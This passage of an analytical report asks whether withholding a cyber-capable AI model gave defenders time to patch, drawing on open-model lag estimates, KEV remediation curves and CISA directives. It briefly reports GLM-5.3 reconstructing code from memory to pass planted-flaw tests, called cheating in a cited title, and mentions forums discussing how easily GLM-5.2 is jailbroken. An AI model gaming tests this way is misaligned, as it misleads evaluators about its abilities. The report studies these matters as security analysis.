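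The research group Epoch AI estimates a longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scores about as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The average lag in general ability was only four months in May, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If Lee and Barry counted back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August, the model matches the best closed models of around February, before Mythos was announced. However, GLM-5.3 and Mythos performed almost equally well in Anthropic's exploit tests. A broad index and a test of one skill can easily differ by this much, especially when the developer has trained its model for that skill.

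Another model with a comparable ability to build exploits became available about 143 days after the announcement, or under five months. Anthropic had expected this to take 6 to 12 months.

### Aisle's small models

Aisle's experiment, described earlier, with the flaws Anthropic had showcased suggests that Anthropic never had much of a lead. The usual objection is that Aisle had shown its small models where to look.

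Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model recognizes the flaw nine times out of ten when shown that function, but it also raises a false alarm on about one in twenty sound functions. It looks almost as good as a much stronger model if it is tested only on the flawed function, but a scan of the whole program produces about 500 false alarms and probably one real finding, all of which someone has to check. A model that can also write a working exploit does much of that checking itself, because a working exploit proves the flaw is real.

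Aisle has stronger evidence than the showcase test. It found the OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic did, and in June it claimed that its agentic system was outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But a specialist company built that system, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary attacker with a small model could do the same.

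The reply to Aisle is weaker for flaws that already have a public fix, because attackers can see from the fix where to look, just as Aisle told its models where to look. They then need to be able to write the exploit, which the public Claude models mostly could not do in June. By October an open model, GLM-5.3, could. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave it Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, and it turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The sceptics assume that attackers don't need the withheld model to exploit a published fix, and that assumption became much more accurate within three months of the delay's end.

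### From benchmark scores to attacks

A benchmark lag measures when a model becomes able to do something under test conditions. Attackers may start doing it later, or sooner.

Several features of the tests make open models look more dangerous than they are. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the target that was put there deliberately. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios that were more realistic, and it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers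 the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but it can't find a flaw that was in the original this way. Irregular saw closed models do the same thing, so the problem distorts the scores more than it distorts the lag between open and closed models.

Attackers may also have little use for the new ability. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in the use of zero-days by mid-September, and guesses that criminals are doing well enough with years-old flaws. Blanco reports, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. A run of critical flaws, which some called "Black October", followed later that month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment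 when the cyber risks of AI models were seen to materialize, but most of what he lists are disclosures of flaws rather than attacks.

The published lag leaves out a reason attackers might prefer an open model even to a better closed one. A company that hosts a closed model logs what its users do, so an attacker who is discovered later exposes their methods and targets. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 removed this risk, because an attacker can run it privately on eight high-end chips. Attackers who had avoided AI agents for fear of the logs would then gain at once all the progress made since the previous November. Users of Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Privately run models leave no records with a provider,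 so the lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence than it seems that attackers aren't using them.

Saxe overstates how close GLM-5.2 came to the best models by repeating reports that it was about as good as GPT-5.5. The government tests don't support that claim for hacking. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was also premature in June. Its title became a fair description around the end of August for an ability at the level of Mythos Preview.

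### Rivals with other access rules

Closed rivals to Mythos Preview appeared much sooner than open ones. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones.

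AISI and CAISI ran these tests with the American models' safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what the public could do with those models. A closed rival model ends the head start only when its safeguards fail. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, whereas Z.ai's restrictions on GLM-5.3 were temporary, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Z.ai held the model back for two weeks, about as long as a maintainer takes to write one fix, so system owners had almost no time to install it.

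Each new public model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try, and they need only one to fail. Suppose each model's safeguards have an independent 80% chance of holding for some period. With one such model available, defenders have an 80% chance of keeping their head start for that period. With four models the chance is 41%, and with five it is 33%. Withholding the only such model therefore raises the defenders' chance by 20 percentage points, from 80% to 100%, while withholding a fifth model raises it by only eight. If the same jailbreak tends to work on several models, withholding the fifth matters even less.

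### Which repairs fit inside the gap

The next table applies these dates to a fix published on 7 April, using the fitted KEV curve.

| When attackers first get the capability | Days after 7 April | Machines still open |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-5.5, if its safeguards failed at once | 23 at most | At least 39% |
| Release of Fable 5, if its safeguards failed at once | 63 | 24% |
| After a lag of four months | About 120 | 17% |
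| Release of GLM-5.3's weights | About 143 | 16% |
| After a lag of seven months | About 210 | 12% |

If GPT-5.5's safeguards were useless, at least the last 40 days of Anthropic's delay achieved nothing against anyone able to use GPT-5.5 as a substitute. If the safeguards on all the closed models held, they made the head start 80 days longer than the delay, so that it lasted until late August. Withholding Fable 5 through the summer would have added protection only against attackers who could get past those safeguards, and none at this level of ability once GLM-5.3 was available to download.

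Maintainers and companies can write and install a single fix well within a four-month gap. A maintainer takes about two weeks once work begins, and the median company that finishes patching takes 43 days, for a total of roughly 57 days. That just fits within the 63-day delay too, but only if someone has confirmed and reported the flaw on the first day and a maintainer starts on it immediately. The four-month gap leaves about two more months for someone to confirm and report the flaw and for a maintainer to start on it.

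Even so, most of the open-source flaws Claude found were still unfixed when GLM-5.3 came out. At the summer's pace of about three a day, maintainers had released about 400 fixes by 28 August, up from about 150 by 9 June. Around 270 of the 400 had been out for at least 43 days. The extra 80 days more than doubled the number of fixes, but the total was still far below the several thousand reports Anthropic had sent maintainers by the autumn.

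The slowest repairs take longer than either period. Device makers take an average of 1.34 years to update a vulnerable library, more than three times as long as GLM-5.3 took to appear. Between 4% and 9% of KEV flaw instances are never patched, so they stay open no matter which rival model comes first.

Closed models have since become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with stronger defences and no planted route in. If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with that ability by about July 2027, and possibly by April. System owners still installing the fixes from 2026 would have until then to install the next set as well.

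## Whether defenders can patch faster when pressed

The estimate that 24% of machines are still unpatched after a 63-day delay assumes that owners patch as fast as they did in 2025. Owners who expect attackers to get a Mythos-class model soon might patch faster, and a remediation curve from earlier years would then understate the benefit of the delay. If owners are already patching as fast as they can, the old curve is a fair guide or even optimistic, because AI models keep adding to the fixes that owners have to install.

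The table uses the earlier two-speed formula, with its fast and slow groups of machines, to estimate roughly how much it would matter if owners took half as long to patch.

| Pace | Open on day 7 | Day 28 | Day 63 | Day 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2025 | 67% | 35% | 24% | 20% |
| Slow group twice as fast | 65% | 29% | 17% | 13% |
| Both groups twice as fast | 50% | 26% | 17% | 13% |

If the slow group patches twice as fast, the share still open on day 63 falls from 24% to 17%. Speeding up the fast group too makes almost no difference by then, because its owners have nearly finished anyway. A limit on what owners can do in the first week would therefore have little effect on what a nine-week delay achieves.

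### The case for a fixed speed

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the breach study described earlier, suggests that there may be a limit to how much defenders can patch in the first week. In all four years of Qualys's records, 60% to 70% of KEV flaw instances were still open after seven days, despite better tools and more official pressure. Verizon described this as a possible first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching. Alex Pinto, the study's lead author, was less cautious when presenting it in May. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes Pinto as saying "We have reached the speed of light" and calling faster patching impossible at current volumes.

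Verizon attributes the problem to a shortage of patching capacity. Abbasi, writing for Qualys, names three steps that depend on people: triage, approval and change windows. In triage, staff work out which flaws matter on which machines. Someone responsible for each affected system then has to approve the update. Staff can install it only during a change window, an agreed time when they may interrupt the system, often at night or on a weekend.

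A company with one change window a month can finish triage and approval in a day and still wait four weeks to install a fix. Working harder doesn't shorten that wait, but managers can change the schedule. Weekly windows would cut the average wait from about 15 days to three or four, although they would also mean more interruptions and more nights of work.

Some of Verizon's own numbers suggest that organizations can fully patch only a fixed number of flaws a year. Multiplying the median number of KEV flaws per organization by the share fully patched gives about four patched flaws in both 2024 and 2025, though combining a median with an overall percentage is crude.

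Counting machines gives a different answer. By day 28, owners had closed about 216 million instances in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, a 59% increase. Broader scanning probably accounts for part of the rise. Both counts could be right if a company can update most of its machines with little extra effort but needs people to track down the last few.

Tod Beardsley, a former CISA section chief, also thinks security teams reached their maximum capacity in 2024. In runZero's *Beyond bugs*, Beardsley blames the volume of alerts, which arrive so quickly that staff miss patches. Beardsley's employer, runZero, sells tools for finding exposed machines, and Qualys sells the automated patching that Abbasi recommends for overcoming the limit. Both companies benefit if customers believe their own staff can't patch any faster.

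The evidence for a hard limit on patching speed is weak. Verizon writes that organizations "at their very best" fix 30% to 40% of instances in the first week, but that range is for all the organizations combined, so the fastest must have done better. Automation could overcome any such limit only if the limit comes from how companies organize the work.

### Signs that owners respond to danger

Owners patched faster in 2024 than in 2022, with most of the gain coming after the first week. Interpolated from Qualys's measurements, the share of instances that a 63-day delay would have left open fell from about 38% in 2022 to 20% in 2024, then rose to 26% or 27% in 2025. But the catalog was new in 2022, and the improvement took two years, while owners responding to an announcement in April 2026 had nine weeks.

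Some owners also patch before CISA lists a flaw. In 2025 they closed 63.7 million instances before listing, up from 48.9 million in 2024, although the share closed before listing fell because the total grew faster. Abbasi attributes this early patching to organizations that use information about attackers to predict which flaws will be dangerous. Routine updating would also close many flaws before CISA lists them, and the records don't separate the two.

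Ransomware provides better evidence. Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), the study by Edwards discussed earlier, found that organizations fixed KEV flaws that ransomware gangs were known to use 2.5 times as fast, on average, as other KEV flaws with similar severity and deadlines.

But an owner can fix one flaw sooner by letting others wait. The ransomware result shows that owners prioritize well under pressure, but it doesn't show that they fix more flaws overall. Prioritizing helps less when a model finds thousands of serious flaws than when a few stand out, because thousands can't all go first.

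Mozilla sped up by moving to roughly weekly minor releases of Firefox. But software that installs its own updates avoids the three steps Abbasi describes, so Mozilla's change is weak evidence of how fast a hospital could patch when it has to test each update first.

### Federal deadlines as a test

In 2015, CISA's predecessor found that US federal agencies sometimes took 200 to 300 days to fix a flaw, and ordered them to fix critical ones within 30 days. CISA says the agencies "vastly improved" after that order. In 2019, it cut the limit for critical flaws to 15 days.

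CISA issued its best-known order, Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 22-01, in November 2021, creating the KEV catalog with 290 flaws at first. *BOD 22-01* gave agencies two weeks to fix each listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021, and allowed CISA to shorten these periods in an emergency. Agencies had to report their progress and could not get waivers. But they faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

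Two years later, Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported in CISA's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000, What Does That Mean* that the share of KEV flaws exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but had no binding deadline. If both groups had started with half their flaws open that long, agencies would have ended at 14% and the others at about 35%. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, also reported that the number of federal systems exposed through internet-facing KEV flaws fell by 79% in one year.

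The difference between 72% and 31% suggests that the deadlines had an effect beyond that of publicity and scanning. However, CISA was judging its own policy, and Goldstein and colleagues don't give the starting levels. Agencies that started with worse habits would have had more room to improve.

Bitsight, which has no stake in the directive, reached a similar conclusion. Federal agencies fixed 63% more KEV flaws by the deadline than other organizations. When critical flaws had a one-week deadline, agencies met it 53.6% of the time, compared with 34.2% for everyone else. The agencies' rate is well above the 30% to 40% that Verizon treats as a possible limit, while the rate for other organizations is within that range. The comparison is loose because Bitsight counts flaws visible from the internet and Qualys counts machines, but the agencies' rate is hard to reconcile with a limit that applies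 to everyone.

Size may explain part of the agencies' lead, because large organizations fix KEV flaws faster. Being part of government doesn't seem to explain it, since the government sector was among the slowest when Bitsight grouped agencies with state and local governments. Even so, agencies missed almost half of their one-week deadlines, and organizations overall fixed only 40% of KEV flaws on time.

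#### The 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5, CISA replaced this system with BOD 26-04. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives as one reason that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a fix and its exploitation. It bases each deadline on four questions:

- Can anyone reach the machine from outside the agency's network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
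- Does the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* and SecurityWeek describe how the answers translate into deadlines.

| Flaw | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Meets at least three of the four criteria | 3 days |
| In the KEV catalog and on an exposed machine, but hard to automate and giving only partial control | 14 days |
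| Other combinations with lower risk | 14 or 60 days |
| Lowest risk | Next major upgrade |

For the most dangerous flaws, agencies must also check whether attackers have already got in, since patching doesn't remove them. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives a suggested timetable in which staff identify the problem within two hours of a KEV listing, save evidence and patch within a day, and write a report by the end of the third day.

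The new rules are better suited than the old ones to flaws that AI models find. A flaw that no attacker has used yet can't be in the KEV catalog, so BOD 22-01 set no deadline for it. BOD 26-04 sets a three-day deadline if the flaw is on an exposed machine, an attacker can automate the attack, and the attack gives total control.

Agencies need ratings for each flaw to apply these rules. CISA says it publishes them for every CVE entry, but Garrity found them for only 45.8% in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells its own ratings. The missing ratings may be mostly for older entries, which would make the gap matter less for new flaws.

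Much of the directive's effect should come from letting agencies put off some fixes. At one agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. In the queue model of Cosandal and colleagues, a team that can install ten fixes a week and receives nine installs each one an average of a week after it arrives. If the team defers 60% of new arrivals and keeps working at the same rate, the average for the rest falls to about a day.

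The flaws the agency defers stay open, so a curve that counts every flaw equally could get worse while it gets safer. Deferring them also carries some risk, because attackers can combine several lesser flaws into one attack, as they did in 2021 with four flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server.

Critics doubt that agencies can keep to the schedule. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that they depend on a fix being available. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Denis Calderone, of the security company Suzu Labs, asked who would make sure agencies assess risk properly after deep cuts to CISA's staff and budget.

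Nobody can test these doubts yet, because the deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026. Cloud companies that serve the government face a stronger incentive than the agencies do. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies them, brought its matching rules forward from June 2027 to the same December date. It will revoke the certification of any service that still doesn't follow them after 7 March 2027.

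### What changed after April 2026

Consultants report a big change in attitudes since the Mythos announcement. Alspach (2026) interviewed several in the autumn for *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*. Kathryn Hall of Optiv said that company boards were now listening to their security staff, though progress varied a lot between organizations. Alspach found that many businesses still faced the same obstacles as before when they tried to fix flaws quickly.

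Jason Lewkowicz of Accenture said that at first, perhaps 80% of the conversation with clients was about patching faster. By October, he said, about 80% was about rethinking the whole approach, including how to find the exposures that matter most. These percentages are one consultant's impression, and Accenture was encouraging the change. The shift is consistent with BOD 26-04, which also relies more on choosing the right flaws to fix than on fixing all of them sooner.

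Spending may have changed too. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, based on research with the Ponemon Institute, says that threats from frontier AI models are forcing companies to reconsider their security budgets. A bigger budget can pay for more staff or better tools, but it doesn't show that a company has installed any patches.

There are almost no measurements to check these opinions against. The scans of medical-imaging servers described earlier are weak evidence, and Qualys's published curve stops before the announcement. It is therefore unknown whether owners installed fixes any faster during the 63-day delay, although most of the people Alspach interviewed thought their clients had become more serious about patching.

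### The cost of haste

Companies have good reason to test updates and install them in stages, because otherwise a mistake can reach every machine before anyone notices. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. The update contained new instructions for detecting attacks and didn't fix a flaw. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

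If the official update for a flaw causes a worse problem than the flaw itself, CISA will remove the flaw from the KEV catalog until the vendor has corrected the update.

A series of outages in November 2026 raised the same concern. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, lists failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), all within a week. The NSA lost an internal network for classified messages on 17 November, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed to patching. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language used by websites worldwide, and after an alert in October some systems did "not come back up" when staff patched them.

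The NSA said only that the network had failed during scheduled routine maintenance. That could include installing the PHP fixes, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict, but the NSA's makes the work sound less hurried than Clayton's does. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays reports that banks had also blamed outages on fixes for AI-found flaws. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug.

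The other outages are weaker evidence that haste was to blame. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing months earlier, in the summer. The government and most of the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or that an attack had caused them. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause downtime. The warning is reasonable, but the size of the risk is unknown because nobody has published how many urgent fixes owners installed that month without trouble.

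An owner deciding whether to test a fix before installing it has to weigh the risk of an outage against the risk of a breach. In an invented example, one update in 200 would cause an outage costing $100,000, and a day of testing would catch it. Skipping the test therefore costs an average of $500 per update. IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. If each day of waiting carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of a breach that size, a day of testing adds about $250 in expected breach losses, which is less than the $500 it saves. If better AI models make attackers four times as likely to succeed, those losses rise to about $1,000, and installing the fix at once becomes the better choice.

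On these numbers, the right patching speed depends on what attackers can do, and owners who patched slowly in 2025 may have chosen sensibly. The example also suggests that delaying a release has a benefit the remediation curve doesn't measure. While attackers lack the model, owners have time to test fixes, so by release day they may have installed the same number with fewer outages. That benefit disappears if attackers can already exploit the vulnerabilities with other tools.

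### What would show that the warning worked

The first good evidence may come from Verizon's next annual study, which will cover November 2025 to October 2026 if Verizon keeps to its usual schedule. A single curve for the whole year would mix about five months before the Mythos announcement with almost seven months after it, so researchers would need to group the flaws by the month their fix came out and follow each group for the same number of days.

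The period between days 28 and 91 deserves the most attention, because any speed-up in the slow group would show up then. On the fitted curve, 20% of machines are still open on day 91 at the 2025 pace, compared with 13% if the slow group patches twice as fast. A result near 13% would be encouraging but not conclusive, since owners got the share down to 14.6% in 2024 without any such warning.

A rise in the number of fixes could hide a real improvement in patching speed. If the number of fixes doubles and owners install 50% more of them, owners are working faster, but the share they install on time falls. Researchers could separate changes in speed from changes in volume by following the same organizations and machines through the year and counting the fixes each one installs. They would also need to include serious flaws outside the KEV catalog.

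The October PHP alert offers a quicker test. Many web servers include their PHP version in replies to visitors, so researchers could scan them from outside to see how many sites updated in the following weeks, then compare that with earlier PHP alerts. Some vendors add fixes to an old version without changing its number, so the scans would make some owners look slower than they were.

Comparing federal agencies with state governments could help separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the new deadlines. Everyone heard the warning in April, but federal agencies don't have to meet the BOD 26-04 deadlines until 7 December. If both groups sped up between April and December, the warning is the more likely cause. If federal agencies start to patch faster than state governments only after 7 December, the deadlines probably had more effect.
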